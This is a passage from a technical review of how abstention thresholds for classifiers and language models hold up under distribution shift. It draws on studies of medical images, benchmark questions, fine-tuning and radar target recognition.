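The last column of the table shows the remedy Zhou and Wang tried. They certified a separate threshold for each calibration group, dividing the permitted failure probability among the groups, and then applied the strictest threshold to every input. This avoids the need to identify a new input's group, which would be impossible if the input came from an unseen generator.

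With a 10% target, violations under the Clopper-Pearson rule fell from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. With a 20% target, violations fell from 30% to 7% and coverage from 90% to 28%. On real images, the remedy removed all observed violations of certified thresholds, but with a 40% target it cut coverage from 70% to 3%.

Part of this loss comes from small samples, since each simulated group had 200 calibration examples. Certifying a 20% target requires at least 39 accepted examples from a single group with no errors, and a 10% target requires 83 by the same formula. The hardest group rarely has that many correct predictions in a row among its highest-confidence examples. More calibration data per group would help, but the hardest group would still determine the threshold for every group.

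The remedy is also not guaranteed to work for a new group that is harder than every calibration group. It has to start from a certified threshold, because uncertified thresholds still had violations in 22% of trials after the same treatment.

### What happens to the whole curve

Other studies measure how well the confidence score ranks new inputs, without fixing a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot analysed the selective-classification gap, which is how far the real curve falls short of a perfect ranking. At coverage $c$, the gap $\Delta(c)$ is at most the sum of five terms:

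$$\Delta(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ covers ambiguous inputs, on which even the best possible classifier makes errors.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ covers errors that a better classifier would avoid.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs.
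- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the uncertainty from a limited amount of test data.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

Rabanser and Papernot's formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ needs a correction. Suppose every input has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1, and the classifier always predicts class 1. At 30% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points. Their formulas give 30 points for ambiguity and zero for both the classifier and the ranking. Defining $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ as the best possible accuracy minus the actual accuracy accounts for the other 40 points.

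Even with this correction, the sum is only an upper limit and its terms overlap, so it is more useful for listing possible causes than for working out how much each one contributes. The main theorem assumes that the population stays the same, and the shift term is an addition to it.

Rabanser and Papernot ran their tests on real images with two datasets. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 contains microscope slides for detecting cancer, and its test slides come from a different hospital system than the training slides. The gap grew on both the damaged photographs and the hospital slides.

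The gap can grow with the error rate even when the ranking gets no worse. If the score ranked inputs at random, the gap at 50% coverage would be 5 points for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 30 points for one with 70% accuracy. Part of the growth under shift may therefore come from the higher error rate.

### Better scores for shifted images

Liang and colleagues looked for scores that rank errors well in a mixture of ordinary images, damaged images and images of unseen classes. They noticed that the maximum softmax probability depends on the scale of the network's raw outputs. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two images and three classes. The raw outputs are −2, −3 and −3 for the first image and 0, −0.1 and −3 for the second, which gives maximum softmax probabilities of 0.58 and 0.51. Dividing every raw output by three leaves both predicted labels the same but changes the probabilities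 to 0.41 and 0.43, so the second image now scores higher than the first.

Liang and colleagues instead use the difference between the two largest raw outputs, called the margin. It is 1 for one image and 0.1 for the other, and rescaling can't reverse that order. (Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be rare, so scale alone may not explain why the margin does better.)

Unseen classes caused a more serious problem. In one test, Liang and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with photographs of objects from outside its 1,000 classes. For most scores, selective risk rose at low coverage until it almost matched the error rate of a system that never abstains, which is about 34%, judging by the sizes of the two collections and the classifier's accuracy. Near the top of these scores' range, raising the threshold increased the error rate among the answers given, so an operator who raised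 it in response to errors could have made them more frequent. Two versions of the margin and a score based on the distance to known images avoided this problem.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh derive the best possible score from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. The best score is their ratio:

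$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

A threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of correct ones. Ranking answers by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that they are correct.

The two densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from training images. One of their scores is high when a new image lies close to training images that the network classified correctly and far from those it misclassified. The best ratio depends on the current population, but the training images come from the population before the shift, so the lemma can't guarantee that the estimated score stays optimal.

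They evaluated the scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 100%. They also reported a normalised area, which corrects for the number of errors the classifier makes and is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The table gives results for one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, with the normalised area in brackets.

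| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Margin | Margin and distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 9.1% (0.54) | 4.8% (0.25) | 4.0% (0.19) |
| Original and sketches | 12.3% (0.52) | 6.8% (0.23) | 6.1% (0.20) |
| Original and damaged | 15.1% (0.33) | 12.6% (0.23) | 11.3% (0.18) |

The combined score was best in all three tests, but the margin accounted for most of the improvement. Across seven test sets, replacing the softmax score with the margin reduced the average area from 8.4% to 5.7%, and adding the distances reduced it to 5.0%.

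The softmax column also shows how much the choice of test set matters. Adding damaged images increased the average risk from 9.1% to 15.1% but improved the normalised area from 0.54 to 0.33. A likely reason is that the mixture is easier to rank. A score can place many errors near the bottom just by giving damaged images lower scores than clean ones. The same score might rank errors much less well on damaged images alone.

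### What the area under the curve hides

To draw a curve for the new population, researchers choose a new threshold at every coverage. For coverage $c$, they find the threshold $\tau'_c$ that accepts exactly a share $c$ of the new inputs, and then use the new labels to count errors. The area is

$$\int_0^1 R'(\tau'_c)\,dc, \qquad \text{where } \phi'(\tau'_c) = c$$

The old threshold $\tau$ does not appear in this formula. In the ten-image example from the start, the area is the average of the selective-risk column, which is 12.8%. If a new sensor lowers every score by 0.30, the highest score becomes 0.69, and the recogniser, whose threshold is 0.70, abstains on every image. If another sensor moves every score halfway towards 1, the lowest score rises from 0.43 to 0.715, so the recogniser answers every image and gets 30% wrong. The area is 12.8% in both cases because neither sensor changes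 the order of the images.

The area also weights every coverage equally, including ones that no operator would choose. Liang and colleagues partly address this by reporting separate areas for coverages up to 10% and up to 50%. They say their results measure the "potential" of a score, and they leave the choice of threshold to future work.

This difference between ranking and thresholds also appears in practice. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained networks to recognise nine diagnoses, using photographs of the back of the eye from two hospitals in Bangladesh. They then tested the system on an outside collection of 800 photographs. Adding a network that examines the optic disc increased how often the system ranked an eye with glaucoma above a healthy one from 81% to 88%.

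With a threshold chosen on the new photographs, the improved system could have recognised 90% of healthy eyes as healthy while detecting 70% of glaucoma cases. But the threshold that recognised 90% of healthy eyes in the original validation data recognised only 26% in the new collection. This threshold separates two answers rather than answers from abstentions, but it failed in the same way an abstention threshold can, because it stayed fixed while the scores of healthy eyes shifted.

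### Old thresholds on new images

A few recent studies keep an abstention rule fixed and allow both the error rate and the abstention rate to be calculated. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) covers conformal prediction on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs. The cutoff comes from clean images. When no label meets it, the method returns an empty set, which amounts to abstaining. The last column below shows the proportion of non-empty sets that lack the correct label, calculated as 1 − (set coverage ÷ share of non-empty sets).

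| Damage | Severity | Empty sets | Non-empty sets without the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 10% |
| Brightness | 5 | 10% | 17% |
| Low contrast | 3 | 17% | 28% |
| Low contrast | 5 | 76% | 78% |
| Blur | 3 | 27% | 32% |
| Blur | 5 | 50% | 54% |

The system abstained more often as the damage got worse, but not often enough to keep its answers reliable. At the most severe loss of contrast, it abstained on three quarters of the images and was still wrong about most of the rest, even though each answer could include more than one label.

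Artificial damage allows a well-controlled experiment because the same photographs appear with and without it, so differences in classes or scenes can't explain a change in the results. But keeping the classes and scenes fixed leaves out much of what changes when a system moves to a new hospital or country. The severity levels also don't reflect how often such images occur in use. An average over all 15 kinds of damage, like the ones behind Rabanser and Papernot's curves, combines mild and severe effects in proportions that may not match those of any real camera.

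Sourav and colleagues tested an abstention threshold under real changes of camera and hospital. They set the threshold for 95% accuracy on the photographs the model answered, then kept it unchanged for two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. The last column is coverage times selective risk.

| Photographs | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers among all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 88% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
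| JSIEC | 67% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| RFMiD | 59% | 33.5% | 19.8% |

The system answered a third fewer photographs from RFMiD than from the original source, yet it made four times as many silent errors per hundred photographs it received. Sourav and colleagues had looked at results on both outside collections while developing the system, so it might do worse on a new collection.

They also tried using unlabelled photographs to correct for changed class proportions. The correction helped some individual networks but generally made the combined systems less accurate. That would be expected if the diseases also looked different in the new photographs.

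The thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues allows an estimate of how much class proportions matter. The earlier 83.7% referral rate came from a stricter setting than the 31% rate on the development dataset. With the same setting on both datasets, the referral rate on the second was 63%. The model answered 227 images in the second dataset and was wrong about 83, all benign lumps for which it recommended a biopsy.

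Malignant lumps were much rarer in the second dataset. If nothing else had changed, the system would have treated benign and malignant images as it did before. The middle row of the table shows the results calculated on that assumption.

| | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Development dataset | 69% | 4.7% |
| Expected from the new class proportions alone | 56% | 11.7% |
| Second dataset | 37% | 36.6% |

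The new proportions account for about 13 percentage points of the 32-point fall in coverage, and only 7 points of the 32-point rise in selective risk. The rest must come from other differences between the datasets, though Sadib and colleagues trained a new set of five networks for the outside test, which may have contributed a little.

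## Experiments with language models

Several experiments with language models kept an old threshold in new conditions and reported both coverage and selective risk, which few of the image studies did. They also cover changes that are common in practice, such as users asking about new subjects, developers rewording prompts, and companies training their models further.

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions. The model gives each option a probability, and the confidence score is the probability of the option it chooses, after rescaling so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one.

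Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this problem early, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They used a BERT model that answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset. As in the haze example, the same score corresponded to very different error rates. Answers that scored 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions.

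Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model to predict whether BERT's answer was correct, using features such as the length of the passage and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training data included unfamiliar questions, but from a different dataset than those in the test. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 48% of questions with the softmax score and 56% with the second model. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. The second model helped most when the test mixed SQuAD questions with unfamiliar ones, and hardly at all when it contained only one kind. These figures measure how well each method ranked the answers, because Kamath and colleagues chose each threshold using the labels of the test questions.

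Some answers were also wrongly counted as errors. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues read 100 answers that were marked wrong but had received high confidence from the second model, and 62 were acceptable alternatives or phrases slightly different from the reference answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem.

### More hard questions

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used the 1,172 school science questions in ARC Challenge. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions at random, set a threshold on one half using the Clopper-Pearson limit, and tested it on the other half. The target was 10%, with a permitted failure probability of 5%.

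They then changed the mix of difficulty. The calibration questions were split equally among easy, medium and hard, but half of the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy.

| Model | Coverage, random split | Selective risk, random split | Violations, random split | Selective risk, more hard questions | Violations, more hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% | 9.9% | 47% |
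| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% | 8.6% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% | 5.1% | 15% |

Even without a shift, violations occurred about twice as often as the permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson limit is valid for any sample size. A more likely cause is that they tested 100 thresholds and chose the most permissive one that passed, without correcting for multiple testing. The test halves are also small, so the measured risk can exceed 10% when the true risk does not. Because both halves come from one fixed pool, an unusually easy calibration half also leaves an unusually hard test half.

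The 47% figure makes the shift look worse than it was. Qwen's average risk rose by about three percentage points, to just under the 10% target, and a system whose risk averages almost exactly 10% will exceed that target in about half of all trials.

Salem and colleagues defined hard questions as the third on which the model was least confident. Sampling more of them changes how many questions have each score, but not how often the model is wrong at that score, which is rare in such experiments. Salem and colleagues do not report coverage for this test, but it can be estimated from their definition. Qwen's threshold accepted 84.9% of the balanced mix, or all the easy and medium questions and about 55% of the hard ones. On the harder mix, it would accept about 77%. For Llama, the same calculation gives a fall from 69.5% to about 54%.

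Salem and colleagues repeated the test with difficulty defined by a different model's confidence, because a shift defined by the model's own confidence might seem designed to make a confidence threshold fail. Violations fell to 31% for Qwen but rose to 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced violations in the original test to 0% for Qwen and Llama, as expected from the earlier proof for group thresholds. Gemma still had violations in 11% of trials.

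Salem and colleagues' full method certifies thresholds for the difficulty groups and for the remaining questions, with a correction for the number of groups. On random splits it had no violations for Qwen or Llama, but Qwen's coverage dropped from 84.9% to 47.8%. To separate the effect of the groups from that of the lower coverage, they also tested a single threshold with the same coverage. With either approach, Qwen's worst difficulty group exceeded the target in only 1% of trials, compared with 70% to 96% across the models and tests with ordinary single thresholds. Answering fewer questions therefore explains nearly all of the improvement, although an operator would still need a method for finding the right coverage.

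### Thresholds from another dataset

Salem and colleagues also calibrated thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, and applied them to ARC. Llama answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when its threshold was calibrated on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered none. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and the procedure found no threshold on MMLU-Pro that let them answer a useful share within the target.

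Most of Llama's extra abstention was unnecessary. Out of 1,000 ARC questions, the ARC threshold would accept 695, of which about 47 would be wrong. The MMLU-Pro threshold would accept only 288 of those 695. Even if all 47 errors were among the 407 questions it rejected, Llama would have answered the other 360 correctly. Excess abstention was therefore at least 36% of all questions.

A fairly small number of ARC labels solved the problem. With 25 labelled questions, the procedure could not certify any threshold, because even with no errors a 10% error target requires at least 29 accepted questions. Llama answered 27.7% of the questions with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100, and 68.2% with 250. Adding the old MMLU-Pro questions to those 250 cut the share it answered to 38.6%, since its errors on the harder questions counted against each threshold.

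Moving a threshold from easy questions to hard ones is more dangerous. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on questions that another model found easy and tested it on questions the other model found hard, 23.3% of its answers were wrong. When they moved a threshold from hard questions to easy ones, with difficulty defined by the model's own confidence, the system answered none of the easy questions. With a threshold calibrated on the easy questions, it would have answered all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

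Some abstention is unavoidable if the model makes too many mistakes on the new data. Let $\mu$ be the error rate the model would have if it answered everything. At coverage $\phi$, at most a share $\alpha\phi$ of all inputs can be errors that the system accepts, and at most $1-\phi$ can be errors that it withholds. So $\mu \leq \alpha\phi + 1 - \phi$, which gives

$$1 - \phi \;\geq\; \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

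*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this minimum abstention rate to check whether an error target is realistic before calibration. Llama gets 17.6% of ARC questions wrong, so to meet a 10% target it must abstain on at least 8.4% of them. It actually abstained on 30.5% with the ARC threshold and 71.2% with the MMLU-Pro threshold.

Kotte also moved certified thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the overall error rate on the new data was above the target. The selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of them. A rule that updated the threshold after each labelled answer failed just as often at all seven step sizes. However, the published rule raises the threshold when errors are rare and lowers it when they are common, which is backwards for a system that answers above its threshold. Unless this is a mistake in the write-up, the result is weak evidence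 about updating in general.

Salem and colleagues could not transfer a threshold between two sets of open questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With the old threshold, no model answered any TriviaQA questions, and the researchers conclude that the two tasks are incompatible. But even calibrating on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions did not produce a usable threshold. The models were probably too inaccurate on TriviaQA, or their confidence scores too poor, to meet a 10% error target however the threshold was calibrated.

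Other transfers went better. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds for long factual answers on one benchmark, LongFact, and uses them on another, FactScore. The risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, although the risk-coverage curve was worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tests a model on 6 frames of each video instead of 18. With the threshold unchanged, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but selective risk barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. The extra abstention seems to have kept the risk from rising, although the model gave only 161 answers with 6 frames, so such close agreement is partly luck.

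### A new prompt

The prompt can also change while the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set thresholds with a default prompt, then asked the models to reason step by step. The table gives coverage followed by selective risk.

| Model | Default prompt | Reasoning prompt, old threshold | Reasoning prompt, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.9%, 7.3% | 67.4%, 20.3% | 36.0%, 6.7% |
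| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9%, 7.7% | 52.5%, 4.3% | 64.0%, 7.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.1%, 7.3% | 35.4%, 4.8% | 46.0%, 7.1% |

Coverage fell by about 20 points for both Qwen and Llama, but selective risk nearly tripled for Qwen and fell by almost half for Llama. An operator who watched only the abstention rate would have missed this difference.

Salem and colleagues explain the Qwen result by saying that the reasoning prompt made the model less certain, even about correct answers, so the old threshold was too permissive. Lower confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because it makes more answers fall below the threshold, where the system abstains. With the default prompt, Qwen answered 869 of every 1,000 questions and got about 63 wrong. With the reasoning prompt, it answered 674 and got about 137 wrong. If the new prompt had only lowered the scores, those 674 answers would have been among the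 original 869 and included at most 63 errors, for a selective risk of at most 9.4%.

With the default prompt, Qwen makes only about 126 errors per 1,000 questions even if it never abstains, so some answers must have changed from right to wrong and still passed the threshold. The error rate at a given score has almost certainly risen too. Otherwise, a large share of the scores would have to be just above the threshold, where errors were already common.

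For Llama and Gemma, Salem and colleagues suggest that reasoning improved accuracy and made the old threshold too strict. The new thresholds do not fit this well. At almost the same risk as before, Llama answered 64.0% of questions instead of 72.9%, and Gemma answered 46.0% instead of 52.1%. If reasoning had helped, they should have been able to answer more. A simpler account is that their scores fell and their risk-coverage curves became slightly worse. (Gemma's starting coverage is also well above the 29.4% it had in the main experiment, for no obvious reason, so its figures deserve some caution.)

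A third prompt, in formal academic language, mattered less. Qwen's risk rose to 7.8%, and Llama's reached 9.9%, just inside the target.

### Nine changed conditions

*SHIFT-JEV* tests a wider range of changes on models that choose from a numbered list of options. The calibration data come from four ordinary tasks: sorting news stories, judging film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and ARC. Some threshold rules also use examples from two more tasks, which differ from the test conditions.

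Three of the nine test conditions are new tasks: bank customers' requests with 77 options, financial tweets with 20 topics, and exam questions from the MMLU collection. Two conditions change the proportions of the news categories, and one adds requests for which the only fitting option is "none of the above". The last three reorder the options, reword them, or add a near-duplicate. With three training runs per model, this gives 27 tests. The table shows the results for a 10% target on two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

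| Confidence score and threshold rule | Violations, 0.6B model | Average coverage, 0.6B | Violations, 4B model | Average coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, certified on all six tasks | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score, certified on all six tasks | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score, stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35% | 2 of 27 | 52% |
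| Conformal sets, answering only if one label remains | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |

Learn-then-Test certified the thresholds, testing candidates in a fixed order. The learned score combines the highest probability, its margin over the second-highest, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. For the third row, the procedure certified one threshold on the four ordinary tasks and another on the two additional ones, then used the stricter. This rule was devised only after the main results were known, so it needs a fresh test. Because the three training runs share test questions, the 27 results are also not independent.

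On the smaller model, the softmax score had three times as many violations as the learned score, yet the two ranked inputs almost equally well, with average areas under the risk-coverage curve of 22.9% and 22.8%. A likely reason is that a probability of 0.7 means something different in a task with two options than in one with 77. Each score can rank inputs well within a task even if a single threshold on it produces very different error rates across tasks.

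The learned score is not always better than the softmax score. On Phi-4-mini, a model from another family that received no further training, the learned score had two violations in nine tests and the softmax score had none.

Results also differ widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. *SHIFT-JEV* gives separate figures for one training run, using simulated input streams and the learned score with a fixed threshold. On the original tasks, average coverage across the three runs was 59% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

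| New condition | Coverage, 0.6B | Selective risk, 0.6B | Coverage, 4B | Selective risk, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank requests | 0% | no answers | 0% | no answers |
| Financial tweets | 0% | no answers | 0% | no answers |
| Exam questions | 18% | 27% | 67% | 16% |
| Requests outside the list | 14% | 7% | 0% | no answers |
| Very uneven news categories | 89% | 7% | 94% | 9% |
| Near-duplicate option added | 53% | 7% | 80% | 4% |

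On the exam questions, both models abstained much more often than on the original tasks but still missed the target by a wide margin. An operator might take the extra abstention as a sign that the system was handling the new questions adequately.

The smaller model was probably right to abstain on every bank request and financial tweet. Among the 5% of answers in which it was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong. It got 19% of the bank requests right, so even if it had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it would have had to abstain on at least 79% of them to meet a 10% error target.

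In a separate test, *SHIFT-JEV* removes the correct option from the list, so any answer the model gives is a silent error. With the learned score certified on all six tasks, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%.

With a 5% target, the full *SHIFT-JEV* method abstained on every input from the four ordinary tasks in five of six Qwen runs, even though its main threshold is certified on those same tasks and there was no shift. It had no violations because it gave almost no answers. Certification was hard to pass because only 400 examples were available and the candidate thresholds accepted between 60 and 350 of them, so a threshold needed a measured error rate below about 2% or 3%. In one run, the strictest candidate failed and ended the search, although later ones would have passed. Certifying the learned score on all six tasks raised average coverage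 under shift to 20% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger one, but with 4 and 7 violations, respectively.

### Alarms and stricter thresholds

An operator could instead keep the ordinary threshold and switch to a stricter one when the inputs change. *SHIFT-JEV* tests several detectors on streams where 200 ordinary inputs come before 200 changed ones.

One detector measures how far each input lies from familiar ones and adds up the unusually large distances. It detected the new tasks and the out-of-list requests in 97% to 98% of streams, usually within about a dozen inputs. This detector and those that monitored confidence almost never detected a change in class proportions, because the individual news stories still looked ordinary and the model was as confident as before.

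Another detector compares how often the model predicts each label with how often it used to. It detected the change in proportions in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 inputs. It gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

Switching to the stricter threshold helped in most conditions, but not enough on the exam questions. The share of streams with a violation fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, as coverage fell from 18% to 9%, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger model. On requests outside the list, the smaller model did worse after switching. Its share of streams with a violation rose from 20% to 38% even as coverage fell from 14% to 5%, because the remaining answers were no safer.

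An alarm also does not show that risk has risen. The label detector nearly always raised an alarm when news categories were uneven, but average selective risk in those cases was below 10% with the old threshold.

### Further training

Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a new task, changes its scores even if users keep sending the same questions. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models on sequences of tasks and tested each one on the earlier tasks. They measured the coverage of conformal prediction sets, so their results do not directly give the share of questions answered.

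The cutoffs came from the models before fine-tuning and targeted 90% set coverage. Across seven sequences of classification tasks, set coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. The most extreme case was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a group of language tasks, where set coverage fell by 31 points and accuracy by 3.

In their most striking example, one model's set coverage on MNLI, a three-way reasoning task, fell from 87% to 34% after fine-tuning on film reviews, while its accuracy barely changed. This example is weaker than it looks because accuracy started at only 30%, slightly worse than guessing, and had little room to fall.

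The sets probably became much smaller after fine-tuning. Before it, they often contained more than one label, since they included the correct one far more often than the model's top choice was correct. Afterwards, set coverage was barely higher than accuracy, which suggests that most sets contained a single label. A system that answers whenever one label remains would then have gone from abstaining on many of these questions to answering most of them, usually wrongly.

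Shihab and colleagues found that, for one model, score changes explained 89% of the variation in set-coverage changes, and accuracy changes explained 18%. The 89% follows almost directly from the definition of set coverage. At a fixed cutoff, set coverage is the share of correct labels whose scores pass, so it cannot change unless the scores do. The weak link with accuracy is more useful to know, because developers usually check accuracy after fine-tuning and may check nothing else.

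Methods that preserve accuracy did not keep the cutoffs reliable. On the most varied sequence, mixing in old training examples reduced the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but set coverage still fell by 22.8 points. Calculating a new cutoff for each task from 200 held-out labelled examples reduced the average set-coverage loss to about 1.5 points. These coverage figures do not measure how large the new sets were. If most of them contained several labels, a system that has to give one answer would abstain more often than before.

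Salem and colleagues compressed their models to use less memory and then set new thresholds. Average risk stayed below 10%, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 75.6% for Qwen and from 29.4% to 5.8% for Gemma. New thresholds also depend on accurate labels. When they flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen's coverage fell to 56.6%, and when they flipped 10%, it fell to 8.5%. Selective risk also fell, because random labelling mistakes made the model look worse than it was.

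### Model size

The largest models tested by Salem, Shihab and their colleagues have 8 billion parameters, and the largest in *SHIFT-JEV* have about 4 billion. Today's leading models are far larger, so these coverage figures are a poor guide to what they could achieve. In Kotte's tests of extracting names from news text, a 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42%, and a 72-billion-parameter model had 24%. To meet a 10% error target, the smaller model had to abstain on at least 35.6% of inputs and the larger one on at least 15.6%.

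A more accurate model meets a target more easily, but its old threshold is not necessarily more reliable. Shihab and colleagues found that set coverage fell by an average of 24.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17.6 points in the 1-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers, so a small change in training moves the scores further. In *SHIFT-JEV*, with the learned score certified on all six tasks, the larger model had fewer violations than the smaller one at a 10% target. At a 5% target, it had more violations but also answered far more of the inputs.

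## Military target recognition and systems in daily use

Military researchers have studied abstention in target recognition for decades. They call an abstention a "non-declaration" and coverage the "declaration rate". Much of their work uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into an image. The radar works at night and in bad weather, but its images don't look much like photographs. The brightest points in an image of a vehicle come from corners and flat plates, and they can change noticeably when the vehicle turns by one degree.

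### The MSTAR operating conditions

Most public research on recognising ground vehicles by radar uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that shows ten types of military and other vehicles from all sides. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the usual test conditions, including the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down.

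| Operating condition | What changes between training and testing |
|---|---|
| Standard | The depression angle goes from 17° to 15° |
| Extended: steeper view | The depression angle goes from 17° to 30° or 45° |
| Extended: variants | The test includes other versions of the same vehicle types, such as the T-72 tank |
| Extended: articulation | Moving parts, such as a turret, are in a different position |
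| Extended: occlusion | Something hides 10% to 50% of the vehicle |
| Extended: noise | Researchers add artificial noise to the image |

Even the standard test involves a small shift, because the angle changes by two degrees between training and testing. A certificate computed from held-out images at 17° would not strictly apply to the test images. The extended conditions change how each type of vehicle looks, so correcting for class proportions would not fix the threshold.

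The MSTAR programme planned early for such changes. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) points out that a method that compares new images with stored measurements is limited to the situations those measurements cover. The programme instead favoured methods that use a model to predict how a vehicle would look in a new situation. Ross and Mossing (1999) describe how the programme ran its evaluations and emphasise keeping them independent.

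The public MSTAR dataset makes independent testing difficult because researchers have had its test images for years. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, so results from different papers are often not comparable. A worse problem is that each vehicle's images share features of the ground around it, and a classifier can name the vehicle correctly from the background even when the vehicle has been cut out of the image. A classifier that relies on the background could have a low error rate and high confidence scores on MSTAR, then become less accurate at a new site, where its scores would no longer indicate how likely it is to be right.

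Recognition under new conditions is still difficult. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, include unseen imaging conditions and new target types among the things a good system must handle. They propose judging systems on accuracy, generalisation, robustness and efficiency, but do not include the declaration rate.

### Limits on errors and non-declarations

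The US Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school, produced a series of dissertations that do treat the declaration rate as a requirement. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, chose thresholds by solving an optimisation problem. In simplified form, it is

$$\max_{\tau}\; P_{\text{tp}}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\text{crit}}(\tau) \leq a, \quad E_{\text{other}}(\tau) \leq b, \quad \phi(\tau) \geq \beta$$

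Here $P_{\text{tp}}$ is the true positive rate for hostile targets, $E_{\text{crit}}$ and $E_{\text{other}}$ are the rates of critical and less serious errors, $\phi$ is the declaration rate, and $\tau$ is the system's threshold or set of thresholds.

An alternative would be to assign a penalty to each kind of error and to each abstention, then minimise the total. Laine and Bauer's article *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) explains that this is awkward in combat, where confusing a hostile target with a friendly vehicle may do great harm but nobody can say how much. A commander may find it easier to state the highest acceptable error rate and the lowest useful declaration rate.

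Laine found that performance depended on how common the targets were, as well as on the limits. The set of threshold combinations that meets every limit can also be very small. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, compared a classifier that models sequences of radar observations with one that matches stored templates. In some settings, 25% of threshold combinations met all the limits for the sequence model, but only 1% did for the template matcher. Such a small set leaves an engineer little room for error if conditions change, though a larger set doesn't guarantee that the chosen thresholds will still meet the limits.

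### One threshold and ten vehicles

*A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (Turnbaugh, 2009) gives enough detail to work out how one threshold affects results for different vehicles. The data are radar profiles of ten vehicle types, recorded at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and separate from MSTAR. A profile is a one-dimensional record of echo strength at each distance. Five types count as hostile and five as friendly or neutral.

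The system compares each profile with stored templates and abstains when the gap between the scores of the two best-matching classes is less than 3% of the range of scores for that profile. This gap is a version of the margin that worked well on shifted photographs.

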